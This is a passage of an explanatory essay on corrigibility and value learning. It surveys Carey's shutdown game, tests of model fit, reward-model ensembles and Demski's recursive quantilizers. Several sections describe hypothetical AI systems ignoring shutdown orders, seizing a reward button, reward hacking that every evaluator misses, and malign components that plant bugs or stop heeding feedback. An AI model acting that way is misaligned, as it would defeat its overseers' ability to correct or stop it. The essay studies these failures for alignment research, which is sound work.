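Carey describes a game in which a robot is uncertain about what a human values but doesn't know that its own reward function could be wrong. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it earns 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A safe action always earns 1. The human knows θ, and the robot has to infer it from the human's orders. In 90 percent of cases the robot has the right reward function. In the other 10 percent, a programmer has typed a plus for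 a minus, so the robot scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. In half of these cases, or 5 percent of all games, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the right orders, the other 95 percent of games add only 1.45 to the average, so the game is worth −1.05.

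Carey then lets the human order the robot to shut down before the risky action does damage. Shutting down has a payoff of 0. The faulty robot ignores the order because it still compares 0 with 2 or 54. The order might change its estimate of θ, but no value of θ would make it prefer stopping.

A little second-order doubt would fix this robot. Suppose it put the chance that its sign was wrong at 1 percent, and assumed that people order a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times. After a shutdown order, it would put the chance that carrying on would lose 50 at 50 percent. The expected value of carrying on would be about −11, so it would stop.

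This works only if someone has thought of sign errors. Carey notes that a mistaken prior could cause the same failure, and that a mistaken discount rate, which sets how heavily the robot weighs later rewards, could cause related ones. A robot that allows for some of these errors will still ignore people when it has one of the others. Carey argues that a reliably corrigible robot would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter".

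No computer could reason over every possible world and every possible value function, so programmers would have to use approximations. These approximations would need to be free of bugs and let the robot learn the right things in every future situation where its values might turn out to be wrong. Carey thinks this would take extreme precision and foresight, and raises the same difficulty for tests meant to detect a bad model.

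Carey invented the numbers, so they don't show how often a real system would contain such an error. But the robot's disobedience doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure, because the faulty robot ignores the order however rare such errors are.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

Most of the doubts so far have been about which utility function is right. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that this is different from doubting whether people have a utility function at all. Assistance games, in which a machine estimates a person's utility function, assume that the function exists, so a learner built on them cannot represent doubt about its existence.

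A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, some pairs of outcomes have no correct ranking, and no utility function can fully represent what people value. A prior over all programs that compute utility functions would then still exclude the correct description of human values.

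Second-order doubt doesn't easily escape this objection. The learner could use W, which looked like an open-ended admission of error, only because a bad act was worth −50 and a good act +10 on the same scale. Adding preferences about how to settle conflicts between values doesn't help either. Spizzirri argues that those preferences are themselves values and can conflict in the same way, so the regress never ends unless someone stops it with an arbitrary choice.

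The objection depends on Berlin's claim, which some philosophers reject. Alexander makes a more modest version of it when he calls utility functions a useful fiction. He says people want different things at different times, and sometimes want a thing but not its consequences. A defender of value learning could accept this and reply that a utility function may still be a good enough approximation.

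Incomparable values might give a learner a lasting reason to defer. If two outcomes have no correct ranking, studying people won't reveal one, so a learner that knows everything else about people could still leave the choice to them. Spizzirri considers handing each such decision to a person but says this doesn't scale.

### A belief in one's own flaws

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the attitude that people want from the AI. The ideal agent sees itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete and possibly badly designed. It welcomes outside attempts to correct it and thinks it dangerous to do anything drastic or strange without asking first. A companion entry on Arbital adds that the agent should also suspect its "meta-processes".

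An AI's doubt about its own inference procedure is hard to express as a set of probabilities. When the programmers try to switch it off, the AI updates on that as evidence. After that update, it is unclear why the AI would still expect its own reasoning to be worse than theirs.

A designer could hold W at 0.3, whatever the learner sees people do at lunch. Each objection would then bring the expected value down to −14.5, and the learner would always stop. Gillen thinks it is easy to write a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs, but that building one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement. The AI would have to grow confident about most things but never about certain parts of its own reasoning. Gillen compares such an AI to someone who follows moral rules even when breaking one would do more good, whereas a person who fully trusted their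 own judgment would break the rule.

Yudkowsky tentatively suggests a belief that applies to itself. If people tried to shut the AI down, it would take this as a sign that its conclusions about human values were wrong and that people would do better without it. It would also believe that any new conclusion it reached by taking this into account was wrong, however many levels up it went. The only conclusion it could trust would be that it should shut down.

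Yudkowsky compares this to a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die in one of them. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Deciding to flee is evidence that Aleppo is the deadly city, so you decide to stay, but that is evidence that the deadly city is Damascus. The AI would be in a similar position with its theories of human values, except that it would have a safe option. Some nonstandard decision theories represent the puzzle well, but different theories reason about it differently, and he doesn't know whether any of that reasoning would apply to corrigibility.

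## The view that the learner should test whether any hypothesis fits

A learner might not need a belief that it never updates. It could instead check occasionally whether its model predicts what people actually do. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't include this check. For example, the first ice cream learner is almost certain that you prefer vanilla after ten scoops from the freezer. Suppose that over the next ten days you ask for chocolate five times and vanilla five times. These requests cancel out and leave the odds unchanged. But under the learner's own model of people, a vanilla lover would ask for chocolate by mistake five or more times in ten requests only about once in 20,000 tries. A chocolate lover would have been even less likely to produce your full record, so the learner stays almost certain of a hypothesis that predicts your behaviour very badly.

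Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Its last step rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which discards the information about how poorly all the hypotheses fit the data. A test of fit uses that information. It also avoids a difficulty with the catch-all hypothesis, because nobody has to write down how people would behave if every specific model were wrong. The learner only has to notice that people aren't behaving as any of its models predicts.

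A learner can tolerate human error without testing whether any hypothesis fits. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) deals with preferences that may be false because of a mistake, a misjudgment or a deliberate attack. But it assumes that the hypothesis space contains the person's true reward function, so the learner only has to find out which hypothesis it is.

### Ten orders on probation

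Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing features can do worse than one that always obeys, and they devised a test to detect missing features early. The robot follows every order during a burn-in period, then decides whether its model is good enough for it to start using its own judgment.

The test relies on a property of the maximum-likelihood robot, which follows the human's first order if any set of weights would make that order the best action. With enough features, such a robot should follow almost any first order. So during the burn-in, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, the robot also works out what it would have done if each order were the only one it had received. If it would have refused more than a small fraction of them, its list of features is probably too short, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it switches to acting on its own estimates.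 This robot did better than the same robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test is less likely to catch the problem when fewer features are missing. A robot with only one of the ten features can explain so few orders that it soon fails the test. A robot with nine of the ten always passes, because nine independent features are enough to explain any of the ten possible orders. Missing the tenth feature may do little harm in the simulation, since the features tend to matter about equally. It would do more harm if the missing feature mattered much more than the others, as the colour of the sky might.

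The robot also never revises the test's result, so if a missing feature makes no difference to the first ten orders, the robot will never detect it, however much it matters later. The test does not carry over to a robot that makes the best use of its prior, and Milli and colleagues could not identify an equally simple property that would reveal that robot's missing features.

### Treating β as something to infer

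Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a test that the robot can repeat every time a person shows it something. Their idea was to stop fixing β in advance. A person who is pursuing an aim that the robot has no feature for will look careless about every aim that it does have a feature for. The robot therefore keeps a joint belief over the weights on its features, θ, and the rationality parameter:

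P(θ, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If some set of weights explains the behaviour well, the belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights and concentrates on the lowest values of β. The robot can flag a poor fit when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights to make a low β meaningful by itself.

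A learner like this would find your last ten ice cream requests odd, because with five of each flavour, the best-fitting β is 0 whichever flavour you prefer. But if it pooled them with the ten scoops from the freezer, 15 of the 20 choices would be vanilla, and the best fit would be a slightly careless vanilla lover with a β of about 1.1.

Physical corrections call for a faster method, because a person may push the robot's arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its modelled features by the same amount:

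estimated β = k / (2λ × wasted effort)

Wasted effort is the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup carried at a lower height pushes straight down and wastes almost no effort, so the estimate is high. Someone who is turning the cup upright may also lower it a little, but by a roundabout route that wastes effort, so the estimate is low.

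The robot converts this estimate into a probability, w, that one of its features explains the push. It then uses w to scale down what it learns:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The constant α sets the size of each step, and the minus sign appears because the weights are costs. When w = 1, this is the ordinary learning rule, which treats every push as evidence about some modelled feature, and when w = 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

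### Trials with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tried the method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When the researchers asked people to keep away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. The other two passed too close to the laptop. All 12 combined still gave the right weights, but the robot's belief about β peaked at about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. More demonstrations made those low values even more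 probable.

For corrections, the robot needed a reference for what a well-explained push looks like. Twelve other people each pushed the arm to change a feature the researchers had named, so the researchers knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. The estimated β was significantly higher for those pushes than for the ones the features could not explain (p = 0.0017). The unexplained pushes still shifted the modelled features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody was trying to teach it.

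The final user study compared the new learning rule with one that kept β fixed. Each of the 12 participants used both rules on four tasks, without knowing how either worked. The robot arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature for one task but not the other. Participants first watched the path they were supposed to teach, so that they all had the same goal.

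When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the rules. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding what they wanted or at doing the task that way. Without a feature for the cup's angle, the robot could avoid learning something false about the cup's height, but it still hadn't learned to hold the cup upright.

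### Declining to learn and obeying

When Bobu and colleagues' robot learns nothing from a correction, it doesn't keep following the correction either. Once the person lets go, it returns to the path it would have taken anyway. Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. A robot working jointly with a person might stop and ask what the person meant, while one that assists people at close quarters might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task.

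Dismissing a push is reasonable for a robot arm that people sometimes bump into, since a person who meant it can push again, but dismissing is a poor response to an order to stop. In the earlier example with stakes of +10 and −50, the learner that trusted its model valued the act at +9.4 before anyone objected and +8.2 afterwards. Suppose a run of objections has convinced it that the model doesn't fit, so it discards the next one. The act then keeps its value of +9.4. The learner has correctly detected that it doesn't understand people, but it now responds less to an objection than it did when it trusted its model.

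Milli and colleagues' robot draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence and obeys. The difference comes from a rule that the designers chose. The test shows only that the learner can't explain what a person is doing. It doesn't show whether that person is more likely to be right than the learner, and a learner whose model of people has just failed can't judge that well. Designers who want a learner to defer when no hypothesis fits therefore have to make deference the default.

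### Errors that leave a good fit

Bobu and colleagues also found that their robot could be confidently wrong. They again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of the paths also stayed far from the laptop. The robot interpreted those demonstrations as being about avoiding the laptop and assigned that explanation a high β. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

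More varied evidence helps in a case like that, because few wrong explanations will fit everything a person does. It wouldn't help the second ice cream learner, which attributes your requests for chocolate to embarrassment. That learner predicts your requests accurately, so it would pass any test of fit while remaining wrong about your taste. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a similar example from software. A human evaluator rates blocks of code and fails to notice that one contains a security vulnerability. A reward function that rewards vulnerabilities then explains the ratings exactly as well as the true one. The learner can sometimes still recover the true function, but only if it knows what the evaluator believed about the code.

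Carey constructed a case that defeats the burn-in test. At each step, a human chooses a better action over a worse one, and the game returns to its starting point. Because of a programming error, the robot treats the two as a single action, and whenever it decides to take that action, it takes the worse one. During the burn-in, it sees the human order the same action at every step, as it predicted, so it passes with a perfect score. It then takes the worse action forever. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to shut down.

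Carey's robot compares its predictions with a record of the human's orders, but that record depends on the robot's own faulty categories. Its designers could add a check that the robot's actions have the same results as the human's, but that check would rely on how the robot perceives results, which could also be faulty. Every test of this kind assumes that some part of the system works correctly. A robot that can detect missing features is still safer than one that can't, even if it never discovers that it confuses two actions.

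A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from a mistake in the noisy-choice model of people. When they asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Under the robot's model, they would have lowered it at once and then moved it along just above the surface. A single demonstration therefore looked careless even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the aim clearly. Real people don't follow the noisy-choice rule exactly, so with enough data a strict test would reject every human model now in use. The designer has to decide how much misfit to tolerate, and Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated paths to set the threshold.

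Following the advice to widen the prior also makes tests of fit less effective. The more hypotheses a learner has, the more likely one of them is to explain whatever people do, including things they do for reasons the learner has never considered. Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A very wide hypothesis space is more likely to contain the truth, but if it doesn't, the learner will need much more evidence to find out.

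### Asking about a gap in the teaching

A more recent paper from the same line of research, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has robots ask people about what the robots can't explain. It starts from an ambiguity in demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop, sometimes close to it and sometimes at a distance. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup level. The paper gives each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature. If β for the laptop is near zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever weight the person puts on the laptop, so the robot can't tell from them which explanation is right.

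Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they are attending to it, so wide variation suggests they weren't attending to it. What counts as wide differs between features, and the robot learns it from simulated paths that either pursue the feature or ignore it. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When learning from these, it assigns a high β to the feature it named.

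In simulations with four relevant features, this method needed fewer extra demonstrations to find good behaviour than asking about features at random. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. When the robot named the uncertain feature, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The effect is small, and the study didn't test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature.

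Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for a person to compare. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and resets its belief about the poorly taught ones, so that its questions concentrate on those. In simulations this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13 percent after five questions and by 11 percent after ten. In another study with 12 people, where the researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis, resetting the belief and naming the feature each improved the result, and they worked better together. In the simulations the robot made its own diagnosis, and it sometimes reset its belief about a well-taught feature and had to relearn it from the answers.

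When a correction doesn't fit any hypothesis, asking about it is better than dismissing it, because the person gets a chance to explain. But both methods choose from a supplied list of candidate features, with a language model screening out irrelevant ones. The robot can discover that nobody taught it properly about the laptop, but it can't ask about people's bodies if the list doesn't include them.

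### When every judge makes the same mistake

Other researchers look for error in disagreement. They train several models on the same problem and treat a wide spread in the answers as a warning. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high measured reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The learner has five estimates of the value of each action and three simulated human annotators. With the settings Singha used, it scores an action as

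score = average value / (1 + spread of the value estimates + spread of the annotators' ratings)

The learner moves around a grid where a trap gives a reward of 4 and the real goal gives 10. On the smallest grid, the method reduced visits to the trap from about 16 to roughly zero. Visits averaged 4 when the method used only disagreement among the value estimates, and 9 when it used only disagreement among the annotators.

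The method explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured disagreement. Singha built that relationship into these experiments by giving one simulated annotator's ratings a standard deviation of 1.0 on the trap and 0.2 elsewhere, while the other two annotators have a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere. The typical spread among the three is therefore about 0.6 on the trap and 0.2 elsewhere. The experiment shows that a learner can make good use of disagreement when it is concentrated on the trap, but it doesn't show that real annotators would disagree most about the things they get wrong.

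Singha recognises that the value estimates can reach "spurious agreement" and relies on the annotators to preserve some uncertainty when they do. But the annotators may agree too. If the estimates and the annotators all overrate the trap by the same amount, both spreads are zero and the score is the full average value. Singha warns that poorly calibrated disagreement or biased feedback could produce systematic errors that are hard to detect.

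Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can and can't measure. Suppose that J judges are equally accurate and each has an error with variance σ². If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the panel's average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

For five judges with σ² = 1, this gives:

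| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The two quantities always add up to the variance of a single judge. If the judges' individual accuracy stays the same, less disagreement means the panel as a whole is less accurate, which is the reverse of what Singha's method needs. Searching over more options makes this worse, because a system that picks the highest-scoring of K options may pick the one with the largest shared error. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how far that option's score overstates its quality grows with the square root of log K.

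They also proved that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by one point. Accurate judges would give the same scores if confident-sounding answers really were one point better. Only evidence from outside the panel can separate these cases, and that evidence has errors too. With a single outside measure, noise in the measure looks the same as an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent, which is most credible when the measures work in different ways, as an exact checking program and a separate judge do.

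Shared mistakes are common in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied ensembles of reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. It found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles failed to prevent, because every reward model gave the hacked outputs higher scores. One formatting pattern appeared in about 8 percent of the human preference data, in preferred and rejected responses alike. After training against the ensemble, the language model used it in roughly half its outputs. Training had pushed the language model towards kinds of output that were unfamiliar to the reward models, where they all erred in the same direction.

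A larger ensemble wouldn't necessarily help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with suitable unbiased reward models, performance approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n members. But developers often fine-tune all the members from the same base model, and adding members doesn't remove the errors they inherit from it.

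A committee of ice cream learners would have the same weakness. If they all assumed that the freezer held both flavours, ten scoops of vanilla would convince them that you prefer vanilla, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Your request for chocolate is the outside evidence they need, according to Afrin and Shihab's proof, but they have already agreed to treat it as a slip.

### A statistician outside the model

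Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking a model is a key part of Bayesian data analysis. The statistician fits a model, simulates new data sets from it, and compares them with the real data. If the real data look unlike almost all the simulated data, the model fits badly. For the first ice cream learner, the statistician would simulate many ten-day runs of requests from a vanilla lover with β = 3. Only about one run in 20,000 would contain as many requests for chocolate as you made.

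Gelman and Shalizi place model checking in the tradition of Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims earn their standing by surviving serious attempts to refute them. The statistician uses the model's probabilities to draw inferences, but not to decide whether to keep the model. Gelman and Shalizi generally find graphs more informative than a single test statistic, since a graph can also show how a model fails. When a check reveals a failure, the statistician changes the model and checks again. A commentary in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

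A learner could run the simulations itself, and Bobu and colleagues' flag for low β does a similar job. The rest of the statistician's work is harder to automate. The statistician chooses which features of the data to compare, and a poor choice can miss the problem, as happened with Carey's robot. The statistician can also check the freezer, find that it holds only vanilla, and write a model that nobody had considered. A designer could give the learner a procedure for inventing new models, but that procedure would be another part of its inference that might be wrong.

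An outside statistician avoids this difficulty only by having the power to replace the model. An ordinary statistical model can't prevent its replacement, but a value learner that acts in the world might. The second ice cream learner, for example, would have reason to stop you if you offered to rewrite its assumption about embarrassment.

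## The view that the learner must accept correction at every level at once

If you offer to rewrite the second ice cream learner's assumption about embarrassment, the learner uses that assumption to judge your offer. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what a learner would need for none of its assumptions to be protected this way. People could then correct anything about it, including how it interprets their corrections.

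Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". The main example is language learning. Children learn English from speakers who make mistakes and from teachers who know only some of the rules, most of which have exceptions. Almost everyone still learns the language, and people can often spot an error in what they have just said. Demski wants a machine to learn correct behaviour in the same way, without treating any source as the final authority.

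Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, objected that English has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Journalism and fiction have different standards that often conflict. The objection is a problem for the example more than for the agenda, since a learner that encounters several standards has even more reason not to trust any one of them completely.

### A ladder of things to specify

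Developers train a machine-learning system to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong its outputs are. With value learning, they don't have to write a loss function for human values, but they still have to specify how the system learns, and a bad specification can lead it to manipulate people. They could have the system learn how to learn, but that also requires a loss function. Each added level leaves something new to specify, but Demski thinks it still helps, because people can give useful feedback and a roughly right loss function at every level.

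Yudkowsky describes the same series of levels in his argument about meta-utility functions. Demski responds by proposing that the system learn every level at once. People can't teach infinitely many levels separately, so this is possible only if what the system learns at one level carries over to others. For example, Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is a good rule of thumb at almost every level.

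A learner that accepts correction at every level at once would have to treat all feedback as possibly wrong. Allowing for mistaken labels is easy. A person who is fairly sure that a photo shows a cat can offer the label as strong evidence instead of as a fact, and contrary evidence can later outweigh it. Reinterpreting feedback is harder, because the learner also has to work out what people meant. Someone who calls a plan "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. If the learner assumes "unusual" but then notices that this person nearly always rejects the plans they call weird, it should go back and treat every earlier "weird" as an objection. It might also discover that the person's judgments are worse just before lunch, and give those judgments less weight.

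Process-level feedback is about how the learner reaches its answers, which can matter even when the answers look fine. Suppose a machine gets a reward whenever a person presses a button. The hypothesis that rewards come from the button best predicts them, and it gives a machine that cares about reward a reason to seize the button. No pattern of rewards can count against this hypothesis, because it predicts them all. People could rule it out only by objecting to that way of thinking about rewards. The second ice cream learner needs the same sort of correction, because it already predicts your requests accurately and you would have to object to the embarrassment theory itself.

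### Why deleting a bad hypothesis teaches so little

In principle a Bayesian learner can accept an objection to one of its hypotheses by setting that hypothesis's probability to zero. Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that this is a very weak way to learn, because nothing carries over to similar hypotheses.

Suppose the learner has ten hypotheses about why people ask for chocolate, each with a probability of 10 percent. In five of them, people ask for it because they like it. In the other five, vanilla lovers ask for it from some hidden motive, such as embarrassment or politeness. You delete the embarrassment hypothesis. The learner rescales the other nine probabilities to sum to 100 percent, so each rises to 11.1 percent. The total for the hidden-motive hypotheses falls from 50 percent to 44 percent, but only because there are now four of them instead of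 five. Politeness, which is wrong for much the same reason as embarrassment, is now more probable than before. With a thousand hidden motives, you would have to find and delete them one at a time.

The same thing happens with a prior over all computer programs. Programs that begin with the same code often work in similar ways, so deleting one should make the others less probable, but it makes them more probable.

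The learner could generalise if it also had second-level hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are sound. Suppose it gives even odds that hidden-motive theories are generally unsound, and expects you to reject any one of them 90 percent of the time if they are and 10 percent of the time if they aren't. When you reject embarrassment as the motive, the odds that hidden-motive theories are generally unsound rise to nine to one.

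But second-level hypotheses can be wrong too. For example, one might be that people reject a theory about their motives when it is true and they don't want to admit it. The learner would then take your objection as evidence that you were embarrassed. You couldn't correct this, because your feedback reaches only the first level. Demski sees no reason to expect fewer bad hypotheses at the second level than at the first. A third level could oversee the second, but nothing would oversee the third.

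Demski would prefer a single level of hypotheses that judge one another and themselves, but it is unclear how to update them. An observation would directly change the probability of some hypotheses, which would then affect any hypotheses they support or count against. Demski suspects this has to violate Bayes' rule. A commenter suggested a simpler design, in which one component reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter admitted that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes, but thought this problem could be overcome.

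### Quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at such a system builds on an idea that Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, developed for a simpler purpose. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong utility function may choose an extreme action that its designers never considered. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10 percent.

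Suppose that one in a thousand of the trading plans a person might adopt would crash the market, and that those plans also make the most money. A maximiser would choose one of them. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent would choose one 1 percent of the time, and a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent would do so 10 percent of the time. In general, if the top fraction q is eligible, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if c is the chance of a catastrophe under the base distribution,

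chance of catastrophe ≤ c / q

Taylor proved the same kind of bound for expected costs. As *When to Use Quantilization* explains, she also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest possible expected utility if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely.

The bound is useful only if catastrophes are rare in the base distribution, which the designers have to choose. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A 1 percent risk per decision, for example, becomes 63 percent over a hundred independent decisions.

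Quantilizers appealed to Demski because they never rely fully on their value function, which suits a learner that can't be expected to have a perfect one.

### Recursive quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a value function to rank its options, a safe distribution to draw them from and a parameter that sets what fraction of them it can choose from. Demski wanted the system to learn all three by quantilizing, so the quantilizer has to produce the same kind of object that it takes in. Each object (V, S, p, o) consists of a value function V, a safe distribution S, an optimisation parameter p and an output o, such as the plan or text that a user wants.

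Each step takes three of these objects, using V from the first, S from the second and p from the third. It draws candidates from S, ranks them by V and picks one at random from the top p percent. The candidates are also four-part objects, so the one it picks can serve as an input to another step, or a user can read its o.

Each of the three inputs can come from an earlier step with three inputs of its own. Two levels of steps require nine starting objects, and ten levels require 59,049. Demski replaces the infinite tower with a stationary distribution, D. If you draw three objects from D and quantilize, the result is distributed according to D again:

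Q(a, b, c) ~ D, when a, b and c are independent draws from D

Adding another level would change nothing, just as shuffling a pack of cards that is already in random order leaves it in random order. The user can draw one object from D and read its output.

Many distributions have this property, and Demski expects plenty of them to be crazy. The distribution of the starting objects determines which one the tree settles on, so the learner keeps several hypotheses about what that starting distribution should be. Feedback at any level changes their probabilities. If you object to a particular way of learning values, the starting distributions that tend to produce it become less probable, and so does whatever else they tend to produce. This lets the learner generalise from your objection, which deletion didn't.

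Demski judged that the design still failed two of the requirements. The more serious failure was the lack of reinterpretable feedback, because the rule for translating a person's comment into an update about the four-part objects was fixed forever. However much the system learned about what people mean by "weird", it would keep responding to the word as its designers first decided.

The starting distribution also went uncorrected. Suppose most of the starting objects are malign, meaning they pursue their own aims. They could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. By the time the tree had settled, the malign objects would have disappeared, so feedback could no longer target them. People could delete them from the starting distribution directly, but the learner would have nothing to generalise from because no earlier step selected them.

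### Reading feedback literally at first

Demski revised the design in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The objects are now question-answering systems, and a step can query one of them for a value function or a safe distribution. People supply the first of each. The first value function takes feedback literally, perhaps by turning explicit ratings into a score and ignoring everything else people say. Later value functions come from the question-answering systems and should use context to interpret what people mean.

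Demski's design tries to satisfy two requirements that are in tension. People should always be able to correct the system, but the system should be free to decide that they meant something quite different from what they said. The second ice cream learner used that freedom to explain away every request. In Demski's design, your objection to the embarrassment theory would go into a permanent pool of feedback. The first step would take the objection literally and rule out any system that relies on the theory, before that system could explain the objection away. You could also rule out systems that fail to penalise others for relying on the theory.

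That protection works only if all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people would notice some problems only after several rounds. By then, Demski warns, the system "can easily stop listening to human feedback on important matters" if it is sure that people are mistaken. Restarting training from scratch whenever someone adds feedback would fix this, but it would be too expensive to do every time, so a real system could only approximate it.

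Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both versions for a newsletter, argued that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback could lock the system into misinterpreting everything that follows, and if it doesn't, the system can't consistently get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that restarting avoids both problems, because all the feedback shapes the first stage and each later stage rereads all of it with a better interpretation. Shah wasn't persuaded, and they left the question unresolved. Demski seems right that restarting makes the order irrelevant, but the later stages can still go wrong if the first, literal reading is bad enough.

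Demski also came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. The bound c/q covers a single step, and each further step adds risk. A poor value function can produce a poor question-answering system, which may then supply the value function or safe distribution for the next step. Suppose a step goes wrong whenever its value function or safe distribution is unsound, and 99 percent of the starting systems are sound. After one step, 98 percent are sound; after five, 72 percent; and after ten, almost none.

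The design could still work if each step made the next one safer. If the chance of catastrophe started at 1 percent and halved with every step, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many steps there were. But Demski had no argument that the risk would fall fast enough.

Even the first step may be too dangerous. Pinning down human values requires selecting a very small fraction q of the candidates. Demski expects many other candidates to have different but equally self-consistent values, and choosing one of those would be catastrophic. If they make up a larger share of the safe distribution than q, the bound c/q is greater than 1 and doesn't limit the risk.

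### Treating the source code as a message

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different approach in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), starting from how people understand each other. Suppose a café sells chocolate ice cream, vanilla ice cream and chocolate cake, and you can say only "something chocolate", "something vanilla" or "ice cream". Taken literally, "ice cream" fits two of the items. But if you wanted vanilla, you would have said "something vanilla", which fits only one. A waiter who assumes you are trying to be understood will therefore bring chocolate ice cream. And since anyone who wants chocolate ice cream will say "ice cream", "something chocolate" must mean the cake.

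Wentworth writes this reasoning as a series of updates. If M is the message, X is what the sender means and P₀ is the literal interpretation, then

Pₖ₊₁(X | M) ∝ P(M is a message that maximises Pₖ(X | M), given X) × P₀(X | M)

In the café example, the probabilities settle after two rounds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasoned in a similar way about where a person had put a block. People rarely think through many rounds, so for an AI system Wentworth would replace the perfect sender with a rough model of how people choose their words.

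The learner would also treat its own source code, including the human model in it, as a message from the people who wrote it. They expected the code to produce a certain result. If the code doesn't make sense as a way of getting that result, the learner can conclude that they made a mistake and do what they intended.

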